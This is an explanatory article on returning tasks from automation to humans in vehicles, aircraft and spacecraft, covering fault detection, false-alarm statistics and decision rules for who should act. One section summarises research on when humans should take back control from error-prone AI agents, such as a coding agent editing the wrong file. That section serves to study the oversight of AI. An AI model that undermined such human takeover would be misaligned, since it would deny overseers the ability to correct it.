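# Handing control back to a human when automation fails in spacecraft and vehicles

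## What it means to hand a task back to a human

Automated systems do much of the work of driving cars and flying aircraft and spacecraft. They sometimes make errors, and one way to recover is to hand the task to a human. For example, a driver may be reading on a motorway while the car steers and brakes by itself. Roadworks block the lane ahead and the car's software cannot find a way around them, so the car sounds a chime. The driver puts the book down, takes the wheel, checks which lanes are free, and steers past the cones.

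This recovery has five steps: noticing the error, choosing who takes the task, transferring it, rebuilding awareness of the situation, and acting. In the example, the software detected its own problem, and the car's designers had decided years earlier that the driver would take over. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres a second, so if the roadworks are 300 metres away when the chime sounds, the driver has less than eleven seconds for the other three steps. Any step can fail even when the others work. The chime might never sound, or it might sound promptly and the driver might still swerve into the next car.

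Task reallocation means moving a task from an automated system to a human or another machine during operation. In a takeover, the human resumes the task, and the chime that prompts this is a takeover request.

### Dividing work between people and machines

Long before anything goes wrong, engineers usually list the functions a system needs and assign each one to a person or a machine, according to their strengths. This is called function allocation. The classic guide is a two-column list that the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1951. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who work for the US nuclear regulator, reprint it in their review for the agency, *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*. Fitts thought people were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising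 judgement. He thought machines were better at fast and precise responses, repetitive work, calculation, and doing many things at once.

Fitts's list gives a reason to hand a failed task to a human, since an unplanned situation calls for improvisation and judgement. It also gives a reason to worry, because many tasks went to machines for their speed and precision, and a person who gets such a task back in an emergency has to supply both. Fitts also compared a machine working on a task with a person already working on it, whereas the driver in the example was reading a book.

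Machines can now do some of the tasks once assigned to humans. Dickerson and colleagues doubt that a fixed division of work still has a role when either a person or a machine could do the task well, and they describe a shift towards reassigning tasks during operation. In one method they report, a person and a robot assemble a device together. An algorithm first divides the work by how demanding each task is, then tracks the person's errors and completion times. If the person slows down or makes too many mistakes, the robot gets more of the work until the person recovers. Their review leaves out research on driving, which they consider too different from running a reactor, so its conclusions apply only loosely to cars.

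After an automation error, the task moves in the opposite direction, from the computer to the person, which is harder. In the assembly example, a working computer measures the person and triggers the switch. When the computer is wrong, the same fault may prevent it from both doing the task and triggering the switch.

### Sharing a task and trading it

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater machines, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) described two ways for a human and a computer to work on the same task. They can share it by working on it at the same time, or trade it by working on it at different times. Handing a task back to the human after an error is a form of trading.

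A single car can combine shared and traded control, as de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) explain in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*. If the steering wheel applies a gentle guiding force while the driver also steers, and adaptive cruise control holds the distance to the car in front, driver and machine share control of the steering and trade control of the speed. A warning light does not count as shared control, because the human still makes the whole decision and carries it out. The computer that stabilises some military aircraft does not count either, because it performs a task that no human could do. If it fails, the aircraft cannot fly, because the pilot cannot take over the task.

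When the machine makes an error, a driver who shares the steering with it already has both hands on the wheel and can feel it pull the wrong way. If the driver has traded control to the machine instead, they have to resume steering from scratch. They are also at risk from the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who supervise a task instead of performing it lose awareness and skill.

De Winter and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether sharing control is better than trading it. One of them defends shared steering as the remedy for the known pitfalls of automation, while another argues that trading is the more promising way to make roads safer. They agree that trading works better in simple surroundings and sharing in moderately complex ones. The evidence is thin, since few experiments have compared the two side by side. Trading alone has been studied far more, and they cite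 one review of 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from an automated car.

### Levels and stages of automation

Sheridan and Verplank's report is also the origin of a scale with ten levels of automation. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated it in 2000, roughly as follows:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human decides and acts |
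| 2 | Offers all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its own program calls for it |
| 10 | Acts without any reference to the human |

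The human has less chance to catch an error as the level of automation rises. At level 5, a wrong suggestion takes effect only if the human approves it. At level 6, the human has to notice the error before the veto period ends, and at level 7, the human has to undo an action already taken. At levels 8 and 9, the human may not know that the system has acted.

A single number for the level of automation doesn't show which part of a task the machine performs, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also divided tasks into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation. Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes a case aboard the International Space Station in which software carried out the actions and the checks that went with them, while people made the decision. Scripted software, with no learned model in it,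 switched an experiment rack on and off by issuing 59 commands and monitoring 236 items of data. Flight controllers on the ground decided when this should happen, and an operator started it with one action.

A human can therefore take back one stage and leave the rest to the automation. Suppose the cameras and steering of the car at the roadworks are working, but its software cannot determine whether a worker's hand signal means stop or go. Only the analysis has failed, so a person could answer that one question while the car continues to drive, which is a much smaller job than taking the wheel at speed.

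Levels and stages of automation are good for describing who does what, but less useful for predicting how people will behave. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber, another human factors researcher, that such models may not match what operators do in complex systems. Even when a model assigns a decision to a human, the human may not make it in time.

### Who watches the road

Cars have their own scale. *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). An early summary of SAE's scale, *Automated driving*, has separate columns for who monitors the surroundings and who is the fallback, meaning whoever takes over the driving when the system cannot continue. Most of the difficulty with takeovers arises at levels 2 to 4.

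| SAE level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Human |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System |

At Level 2, the driver supervises the automation. Mercedes classes its new point-to-point system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, as Level 2. Its drivers must pay attention, keep their hands on the wheel and take over whenever necessary (DeMattia, *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*).

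The driver who is reading belongs at Level 3. SAE calls this person the "fallback-ready user", and Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* lists the user's duties. The user must respond in good time to a request to intervene and to a vehicle failure that affects the driving, such as a broken steering part. The user then decides whether and how to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as a safe stop. The list does not include watching for obstacles that a working system has missed.

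At Level 4 the vehicle has to reach that stable state without help. The border between Levels 3 and 4 is less sharp than the table suggests. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that the 2021 revision allows some automated fallback at Level 3 and some alerts to people in the vehicle at Level 4. The practical difference is whether safety depends on someone answering the alert.

These levels describe the roles that designers intend people to have, regardless of what people actually do. In SAE International's example, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. A car can therefore meet the definition of Level 3 even if the person in it is asleep.

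Regulators have started to close that gap, and carmakers' plans make the work urgent. Volkswagen has begun Level 3 tests in Hefei, China, and aims to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). General Motors plans a system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, starting with an electric Cadillac for the 2028 model year (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). In August 2026 China's industry ministry published a mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, which it plans to bring into force on 1 July 2027. The standard requires Level 3 systems to monitor whether the driver is able to take over (蔺, 2026, *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*).

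A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. Their benchmark is the performance of a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The international motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but wants the roles of "driver" and "fallback user" to be clear and consistent across regulations. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* adds that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving.

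### Four kinds of recipient

Drivers are the least prepared of the people who may have to take over a task. They hold an ordinary licence, and many have never practised a takeover.

Pilots and spacecraft crews are also on board, but they train for the job. NASA-STD-8719.29 (NASA, 2023), the agency's technical standard for spacecraft that carry people, defines "crew" as only those on board who have trained to monitor, operate and control all or part of the system. It defines "manual control" as the crew's ability to bypass the automation and control the spacecraft directly.

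Ground controllers work in teams, so one may watch the power supply while another watches the spacecraft's orientation. Frank sorts their work during a mission into monitoring the spacecraft, planning its activities, carrying out the plans and managing faults. A team can bring more expertise to a fault than a small crew can, but its distance from the spacecraft delays communication. NASA's simulations used delays of 1.2 to 5 seconds for missions to the Moon and 300 seconds for Mars. With the Mars delay, nobody on Earth can take over a task that must be done within five minutes.

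Remote operators do a similar job for driverless road vehicles, over a data link and in traffic. They are recent enough that SAE International had to add terms for remote support, which *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists among that year's main changes.

### Three kinds of automation error

Which of these people can help depends on how the error appears. The easiest case is a reported fault. For example, a radar stops sending data, a self-check detects the loss, and the system raises an alarm.

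A system can also reach a limit that it can detect, even when every part is working. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* describes a Level 3 feature for slow, dense traffic on divided highways. When the traffic clears or the highway is about to end, the feature alerts the driver in time to resume driving. A snowstorm may also trigger the alert. Such limits are often predictable, so the system can request the handover early.

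A silent failure is an error that the automated system neither detects nor reports. For example, the car at the roadworks might classify the cones as harmless and drive on. No chime would sound, and four of the five steps would never begin unless somebody noticed the error.

SAE's definitions mainly cover errors that produce a signal. In the SAE International (2016) version, the fallback begins after a system failure that affects the driving, or when the vehicle leaves the conditions the system was designed for. When a car misreads the cones, its software detects neither. A Level 2 driver should be watching and may catch the mistake, but a Level 3 driver is allowed to be reading, so Level 3 removes the one observer who did not depend on the car's sensors.

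Silent failures predate machine learning. A sensor can drift and still give plausible readings, and ordinary software can correctly execute a rule that its programmers got wrong. Learned systems make the problem worse because their confidence scores can be wrong along with their answers. A neural network that classifies objects produces an answer for almost any image, including images unlike anything in its training data, and its confidence score comes from the same calculation. The network may label a barrier as open road with high confidence while the camera, processor and program all work as designed. A self-check for broken components will then find no fault, and a system that requests a takeover only when confidence is low will not send a request.

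## How an automation error is noticed

To notice an error, someone or something has to compare what the machine is doing with what it should be doing. The standard can be a stored answer, a second computer's output, a physical limit or the driver's own view of the road. The car that mistakes the cones for harmless objects has nothing to check its answer against, so it drives on without sounding a chime. An error can also go unnoticed when it affects both sides of the comparison in the same way, or when the difference is too small to count.

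### Checks inside the machine

A built-in test gives a component a problem whose answer engineers already know. For example, a computer can add up the contents of its memory at start-up and compare the total with a stored value. A separate timer can restart the computer if it stops responding. Such tests find dead sensors, broken wires and damaged memory. They can miss a fault that comes and goes between tests. They also miss most design errors, because a program with a wrong rule still passes a test of whether it is running as written.

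Software can also check readings against physical limits. A car cannot move 50 metres sideways in a tenth of a second, so a position reading that shows it doing so is wrong. This check misses errors that are physically possible, such as a speed sensor that reads 5% low or a car that drives steadily towards a closed lane.

Aircraft and spacecraft often carry redundant channels, which are several computers or sensors doing the same job in parallel. If two channels disagree, at least one is wrong, and with three, the system can reject the one that differs from the other two. Two healthy sensors never agree exactly, so designers have to decide how much disagreement to tolerate, and a slow drift can stay under that threshold for a long time. The comparison fails in a common-cause failure, where one fault disables two or more things meant to back each other up. For example, three computers running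 the same faulty program will produce the same wrong answer.

Comparison also works on data inside a single computer. Radiation can flip a bit of memory from 0 to 1, which engineers call a single event upset. Daniels (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, described the defences in the Airbus A380's landing gear system, which he had worked on. The system had several channels, so an upset in one did not affect the others. Its software also kept three copies of critical data, one with every 0 and 1 swapped. If radiation changed one copy, the software could detect the mismatch and repair that copy. The swapped copy also helps detect cruder faults, such as one that writes zeros over all three copies, because the copies would then be inconsistent. But if the value was already wrong when the software copied it, the copies are consistent and the comparison does not detect the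 error.

### The Airbus A320 event of October 2025

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives these details in its preliminary report, reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026).

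The suspect part was an elevator aileron computer, or ELAC, which helps control the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. It runs conventional software, with no learned model. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, from the French accident investigators (BEA), gives the first American data. The nose-down movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and it probably happened while the aircraft was switching from one ELAC to another. Switching computers is one way a redundant system recovers from a fault, so the movement may have occurred during the recovery.

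AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes JetBlue's fault report, which included a message about a pitch fault in the second elevator aileron computer (ELAC). Technicians used flight recorder data to trace the problem to that computer. They replaced it, and the system then passed its test, but the test could not show whether other aircraft had the same weakness.

Four weeks after the flight, Airbus (2025) announced that a separate analysis had shown that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and that many A320-family aircraft could be vulnerable. Its alert to airlines, also quoted by AeroInside, named one version of the elevator aileron computer (ELAC) running L104 software. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) warns that a malfunction could move the elevators far enough to overload the aircraft's structure.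 It estimates that about 550 of the 2,007 US-registered aircraft of the affected models might need a modified or replacement computer.

The radiation explanation comes from Airbus. The NTSB's preliminary report mentions a concern about the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor, but does not mention radiation. *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), which the European regulator EASA issued in July, does not mention radiation either. It still lists the computer's malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor". Corrupted data is therefore plausible, but investigators have not yet confirmed it as a cause.

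### Announcing faults before they become failures

On the A320, the injuries came from a few seconds of unwanted movement. An earlier warning can give people more time to act, and clause 4.3.6 of NASA's standard for crewed spacecraft requires a system to detect and announce faults that affect critical systems or the crew's health. A fault is any undesired state, including one that has not yet stopped anything from working. A failure means that a part can no longer do its job within specified limits. A cooling pump that draws more current every day but still moves enough coolant has a fault but has not failed.

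According to NASA, the crew needs to know about more than broken parts. Its definition of a fault includes software and operational anomalies, which an alarm for failures alone could miss. A small fault can also lead to a failure in a larger system.

NASA acknowledges that engineers cannot detect every catastrophic fault in time to prevent disaster, and that it is very difficult to prove that complex software will never behave dangerously. Its standard therefore also requires a way to limit the harm when critical software produces wrong outputs.

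Announcing faults as well as failures produces more alarms, many of them for conditions that never become dangerous. Aircraft designers therefore grade alerts, so that a minor fault appears as a line of text and an engine fire sets off a bell and a red light. Grading helps the crew decide what to deal with first, but it does not make the alarms more accurate.

### When a learned system is unsure

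A neural network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer, so developers look for other signs of an error. They can train several networks separately and compare their answers. If four networks label an object as a barrier and the fifth labels it as open road, the disagreement is a reason for the car to slow down or request a takeover. This is a form of the redundant-channel method and has a similar weakness. If the networks were trained on the same recordings, and those recordings contain no examples of an unusual barrier, they may all make the same mistake.

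A novelty detector measures how much the current scene differs from the training data, so it can flag a carnival float that the car would have handled well and miss an error on an ordinary street.

Some developers try to predict failures before they happen. They collect recordings of automated drives and mark each disengagement, the moment when the automation switches off or a human takes control. They then train a separate model to recognise the seconds before a disengagement. On the road, this model continuously estimates the risk of one, and the car warns the driver when the estimate crosses a threshold.

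The recordings limit what such a predictor can learn. A cautious test driver may take over when the car would have coped, which teaches the model to warn about harmless situations. If the car makes an error that nobody notices, the recording contains no disengagement, and the model learns to treat those seconds as safe. It may then miss the same kinds of error that the test drivers missed.

A predictor's lead time, the interval between its warning and the failure, has to be judged together with its false alarm rate, because a lower threshold usually gives earlier warnings but more false ones. At 100 km/h, a five-second warning gives the driver about 140 metres. If the predictor assesses the road once a second and wrongly predicts a failure in 1% of safe seconds, it makes about 36 false predictions an hour. Even if many of these come in clusters that the car can merge into one warning, few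 drivers would put up with the rest.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose a fault occurs in 1 of every 10,000 hours. The monitor catches 99% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 hours without one. Over a million hours, the results are roughly these:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
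| Fault | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No fault | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |

The monitor raises about 1,099 alarms, of which 99 are real, so its positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are real) is about 9%.

Reducing false alarms raises a monitor's positive predictive value much more than catching more faults does. A monitor that caught all 100 faults would still have a positive predictive value of only about 9%. If false alarms fell to 1 in 10,000 fault-free hours, about half of all alarms would be real. For nine in ten alarms to be real, the monitor could raise a false one only about once in 91,000 hours.

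An operator with the original monitor would hear about ten false alarms for every real one, and would reasonably expect the next alarm to be false. In experiments, people less often act on an alarm without checking it when a smaller share of the alarms is real. Checking is sensible if there is time. A spacecraft's ground team may have hours to look through the data, but a driver at 100 km/h who spends three seconds checking covers more than 80 metres. Ignoring the alarm saves that time but risks missing a real fault.

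A false alarm can also lead a driver to take the wheel or a pilot to switch off a working system, and that transfer of control carries its own risk. With ten unnecessary transfers for every necessary one, even a small risk per transfer adds up.

### How accurate a warning aid has to be

A poor warning aid can be worse than none. In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon tried to find the point at which that happens. They collected 16 studies in which people did a task both with and without an imperfect aid, according to *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The people could always see the raw data, and they knew that the aid made mistakes.

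The studies gave 35 comparisons. Wickens and Dixon scored each one 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly harmed it and 0 if it made no clear difference, with 2 and −2 for a few more extreme results. They fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's reliability, meaning the share of cases it got right. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. Below that point, an aid was more likely to harm performance than improve it.

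Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis more rigorously. They removed studies without a proper comparison, added three others, and measured how large each effect was instead of only whether it was significant. They estimated the crossing point at 65% from 34 comparisons in 12 studies, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the results.

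The evidence for any threshold is weaker than the single figure suggests. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without those two studies, the data would have no crossing point. Other studies found large benefits from aids of similar quality, including one in which people used an aid that was right 67% of the time to search a display for targets.

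The kind of error may also matter. In one of the two studies that found harm, students flew a simulated aircraft with an aid that was right 60% of the time. One version of the aid caught every problem but raised many false alarms, and performance fell sharply on both measures. Another version raised no false alarms but missed 80% of the problems, and performance fell less on one measure and rose slightly on the other. Across all 12 studies, though, Rein and colleagues found no reliable link between false alarm rates and performance.

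The 70% threshold is also easy to misapply to rare faults. The monitor in the table is right in 99.9% of all hours even though 91% of its alarms are false, because in nearly all of those hours there was no fault and it stayed silent. A dead monitor that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.99% of hours.

Rein and colleagues studied software that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close. Whether it seemed reliable enough depended on which uneventful cases the engineers counted. It scored above the whole confidence interval for the threshold of acceptable reliability when they included a large set of cases in which it had correctly stayed silent, and below the interval when they included none. For a takeover alarm, the share of alarms that are real and the share of faults it misses are more useful than overall reliability.

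People do not match their trust closely to an aid's quality either. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold at around 75% and notes that people may keep depending on an aid below it, even when ignoring it would be better. People can also underuse a good aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants decided whether a signal was present with help from an aid that also showed how certain it was. The aid was fairly accurate, equivalent to about 93% correct for an unbiased judge, but participants used it so poorly that they gained much less from it than pairs of people gained from each other.

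### Drivers who see the hazard and do not act

When every automatic check misses an error, only a person can catch it. A Level 2 driver can see without a fault code that the car is heading for an obstacle, but also has to realise that the car will not deal with it.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments at Volvo Cars with 106 drivers. The drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes while following another car, which then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders to supervise had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. With 76 drivers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%.

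The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise, but this did not prevent the crashes either. Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to a mismatch between what the drivers expected and what the car did. After the automation had handled everything for half an hour, many drivers did not understand that they now had to act. Very reliable automation can make this worse, because each uneventful kilometre gives drivers more reason to expect that the car will cope.

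*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports a simulator study in which drivers met three hazards that required a response. With hands-off automation, they made their first relevant manoeuvre later than in manual driving, and with less time left before a collision. Most of them had acted early when driving manually. The researchers found one isolated difference between automated and manual driving in when drivers first looked at a hazard, and they suspected it was due to chance. The delay therefore seems to have come mostly after the drivers had looked.

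A camera that monitors the driver's eyes, or a sensor in the steering wheel, would therefore have detected no problem with many of the drivers who crashed on Volvo's track. Victor and colleagues recommend that carmakers either build automation that does not rely on the driver, or make it unmistakable that the system only assists and that the driver must actively share control.

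## Choosing between the human, the automation and a simpler backup

Once someone has noticed an error, the task should go to the person or system likely to handle it best. On Volvo's test track, more than a quarter of the drivers in one group hit an obstacle while looking at it. An automatic braking system might have stopped in time, but it might also brake hard for a shadow on an empty road. Designers have to weigh the risk of failing to brake in time against the risk of braking needlessly, usually years before the error happens.

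### Comparing expected costs

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a simple way to decide whether a person or a machine should detect a failure, by comparing the expected value of each choice. The calculation requires the probability of a failure, the rates at which each misses real failures and reacts to false ones, and the benefits and harms of right and wrong decisions.

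If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost of each candidate is:

expected cost = p × P(miss) × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × P(false action) × cost of a false action

Here p is the probability that a failure is present. Suppose a spacecraft's fuel line may be leaking, and either a computer or a crew member could have the job of closing the valve. Missing a leak costs 1,000 units and closing the valve needlessly costs 100. The computer misses 5% of leaks, and closes the valve in 2% of the cases without a leak. The crew member misses 20% of leaks but almost never closes the valve needlessly, doing so in only 0.1% of cases. The expected costs per check are then:

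| Chance of a leak | Computer | Crew member |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.05 | 0.30 |
| 1% | 2.48 | 2.10 |
| 1.25% | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| 10% | 6.80 | 20.09 |

The crew member is the better choice when p is below about 0.0125, or one leak in 80 checks, and the computer is better above that. When leaks are very rare, almost every check is on a sound fuel line, so most of the harm comes from the computer's needless closures. The crew member's misses matter more as leaks become more common.

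The crossing point depends heavily on the inputs. If the loss from a missed leak were 10,000 units, the computer would be the better choice above about 0.13%. If the crew member were busy and missed half of all leaks, the computer would be better above about 0.42%.

An alarm can also change which choice is better, because it raises p. The monitor described earlier watched for a fault that occurred in 1 of every 10,000 hours, and about 9% of its alarms were real. With the error rates above, the human would be the better choice before the alarm and the computer after it. This comparison holds only if the computer's errors are independent of the alarm's. If both relied on the same faulty pressure sensor, the reading that set off a false alarm would probably also make the computer close the valve.

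The human's miss rate is the hardest number to obtain because it changes with fatigue, practice and workload, and serious failures are too rare to give much data. The formula also leaves out time, so a correct decision counts the same however late it comes.

### The last seconds before take-off

When an engine fails during take-off, pilots use a decision speed called V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the weather and the runway. Below V1 they should stop, and above it they should take off and then make an emergency landing. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, notes that they have only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, understand it, decide, and begin to stop. At 140 knots, an aircraft travels about 72 metres every second.

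The alert may be false, and a blown tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. Inagaki built a probability model in which the sensor can be wrong, the pilot can misunderstand the situation or hesitate, and wrong or late decisions have costs. He then compared the expected losses after an alert. Within this model, he proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority over the decision:

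- Far below V1, the pilot should decide.
- Very close to V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed.
- Between these speeds, the choice depends on the situation.

A moment's hesitation matters little at low speed, when plenty of runway is left, but near V1 the aircraft can accelerate during that moment past the highest speed from which it can safely stop.

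Better displays could make the pilot's decision easier. The message "Engine failure" means stop before V1 and continue the takeoff after it, so the pilot has to interpret it under extreme time pressure. Inagaki showed that the pilot could keep authority throughout if the display instead gave the instruction "Go" or "Abort". But in experiments with Takae and Moray in 1999, he found that improving the display did not match the accuracy of moving authority between the pilot and the computer. With an "Abort" instruction, the computer also makes much of the decision, and the pilot has a second or two to disagree.

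In practice, the pilot usually makes the decision. Inagaki's argument is about what would work best under his assumptions. To apply it, an aircraft would need a computer that could estimate whether the pilot was about to hesitate.

The best choice also depends on the goal. Inagaki and two colleagues compared levels 5, 6 and 7 of the ten-level automation scale in a simulated emergency procedure at a nuclear power plant. The tasks took the least time at level 6, where the computer acts unless the human vetoes it in time. The operator's mental workload was lowest at level 7, where the computer acts and then informs the human.

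### Errors that come in clusters

One error can signal that more will follow. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, study this problem in AI agents, programs that use language models to carry out long tasks. A coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, and the results of that edit may then mislead it again.

They represent the risk with a Hawkes process, a mathematical model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. In its simplest form:

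current error rate = baseline rate + the remaining effects of past errors

For example, suppose an agent normally makes one error an hour, and each error initially raises that rate by two an hour. If the increase halves every ten minutes, the rate is three an hour just after an isolated error, two after ten minutes and 1.25 after half an hour. A supervisor might take control straight after the error and hand it back once the rate has fallen.

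Yan and colleagues model two modes. In one, a human directs the work with AI assistance and chooses how carefully to check it. In the other, a fixed AI policy works alone with only a small automatic safeguard. The model penalizes human control more heavily than AI control, and it adds a penalty for each switch to discourage repeated handovers. The switching penalty is sensible because people perform worse when control changes too often. Inagaki cites an experiment in which a tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and very short cycles disrupted performance.

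Yan and colleagues trained software to choose when to switch. In synthetic experiments, it scored better than either permanent human control or permanent autonomy. Permanent human control gave the highest final quality and the least variation, but it had the highest operating cost.

The evidence that errors cluster comes from real recordings of AI agents, and none of it comes from vehicles or spacecraft. One dataset contains 163 coding sessions from five software projects, and the researchers tested their predictions on 78 sessions with 52 errors. The other contains 950 runs of agents on tasks with competing goals and constraints, with 270 failures. In both, a model that used earlier errors predicted later ones better than a matching model that ignored them. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory and the coding labels as provisional.

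Their approach also assumes that human checking makes errors less likely to spread and that the supervisor sees each error promptly. These assumptions may not hold on a road. A silent failure breaks the second one, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that errors can build up before a late takeover.

In Yan and colleagues' model, higher risk favours giving control to the human, while in the fuel-line example it favoured the computer. The results differ because the computer in the fuel-line example was better than the crew member at catching leaks, whereas Yan and colleagues assume that the machine is causing the errors and that the human is more reliable. A driver who has just looked up from a book may not be more reliable than the car for the first few seconds, even if the car is making mistakes.

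### Who may start the transfer

Many designers follow a principle called human-centred automation, under which the human always has final authority. Inagaki places the principle's limit at level 5 of the ten-level scale, where the computer acts only with the human's approval. One reason for the principle is that computers can fail because of broken hardware, faulty software or bad data. If a computer is allowed to decide when to transfer control, the operator also has to watch for mistakes in that decision.

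People who most need help from automation may be too busy to switch it on. In laboratory studies that Inagaki reviews, people managed one task more efficiently if they decided when to automate another. However, automatic switching could work better when the workload changed suddenly, and tired people were less likely to switch the automation on when they should have. These studies tested handing a task to a machine, so they give only indirect evidence about taking one back.

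Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, give a mathematical case for sometimes letting the machine start the transfer. In their example, the car ahead brakes sharply and the driver does not respond. A computer has to detect both the danger and the driver's inaction, and can then either sound a warning or apply the brakes:

P(braking prevents a crash) = P(detects danger) × P(detects inaction)

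P(warning prevents a crash) = P(detects danger) × P(detects inaction) × P(driver responds)

If the computer detects 95% of dangers and 99% of cases where the driver fails to act, braking prevents about 94% of these crashes. If only 80% of drivers respond properly to a warning, the warning prevents about 75% of them. Braking does better whenever some drivers fail to respond, as long as the brakes work and there is room to stop.

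The drawback is that the computer can detect a danger that isn't there. A false warning annoys the driver and reduces trust, while false braking can cause a rear-end collision. Waiting for more data can reduce false detections, but it leaves a warned driver less time to act. The delay matters less for automatic braking, which doesn't have to wait for the driver to react.

Other options fall between a warning and full machine control. If a driver starts to move into the path of a faster car, the steering wheel can become stiffer but still turn if the driver uses more force. Inagaki and Sheridan call this soft protection. With hard protection, the car ignores the driver's steering for a while, so a driver who has seen something the sensors missed can't override it.

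Human overrides can be partial too. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of a self-parking car. A driver who sees small children approaching can pause the car until they have passed. To keep the car off the soil around a tree, the driver can take over the parking or tell the system to change direction further from the tree. In each case, the automation resumes afterwards, so the driver still has its help for the rest of the manoeuvre.

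The worst time for automation to hand control to a human is when it can no longer control the vehicle. Sheridan and Nadler (2006), in *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, describe an ATR-72 airliner that flew into icing conditions near Chicago in 1994. The crew could see ice on the wings but did not know that the autopilot was countering a tendency to turn right. When the autopilot reached its limit, it disengaged, as designed. The aircraft rolled sharply and pitched down, and the surprised crew could not recover.

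In a similar event in 1985, the autopilot of a China Airlines Boeing 747 countered a roll after an engine lost power. The pilot missed the few signs of this, such as the control wheel turning left, and switched to manual only after the aircraft had pitched down and a wing had dropped. He regained control at 9,500 feet. Both autopilots were conventional systems. An earlier transfer, or a clear warning that the autopilot was nearing its limit, would have made either crew's task easier.

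### Overrides and aborts in crewed spacecraft

Clause 4.4.2 of NASA's standard for crewed spacecraft requires that the crew be able to override high-level software, including automatic aborts and changes of mode. The exception is when the transition to manual control would itself cause a catastrophic event, such as a death or the loss of a major part of the spacecraft. For example, a vehicle might start to tumble between the computer's last command and the crew's first one, which would make an override dangerous even if the crew could fly the vehicle well once they had control.

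A related clause, 4.5.1, requires that the crew be able to control the spacecraft's path and orientation manually. It allows an exception during the atmospheric part of a launch, roughly the first 100,000 feet, if engineers have shown that tight structural and thermal limits remove the benefits of manual control. During this phase, the crew typically gets those limits only from the automated guidance, so manual control would have no benefit if they could only follow its instructions by hand.

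Clause 4.7.1.3 goes further and requires the spacecraft to start an abort automatically if it detects that the launch rocket is about to fail catastrophically. The abort separates the crew's spacecraft from the rocket and brings the crew back to Earth. NASA requires this because there may be too little time for anyone to decide.

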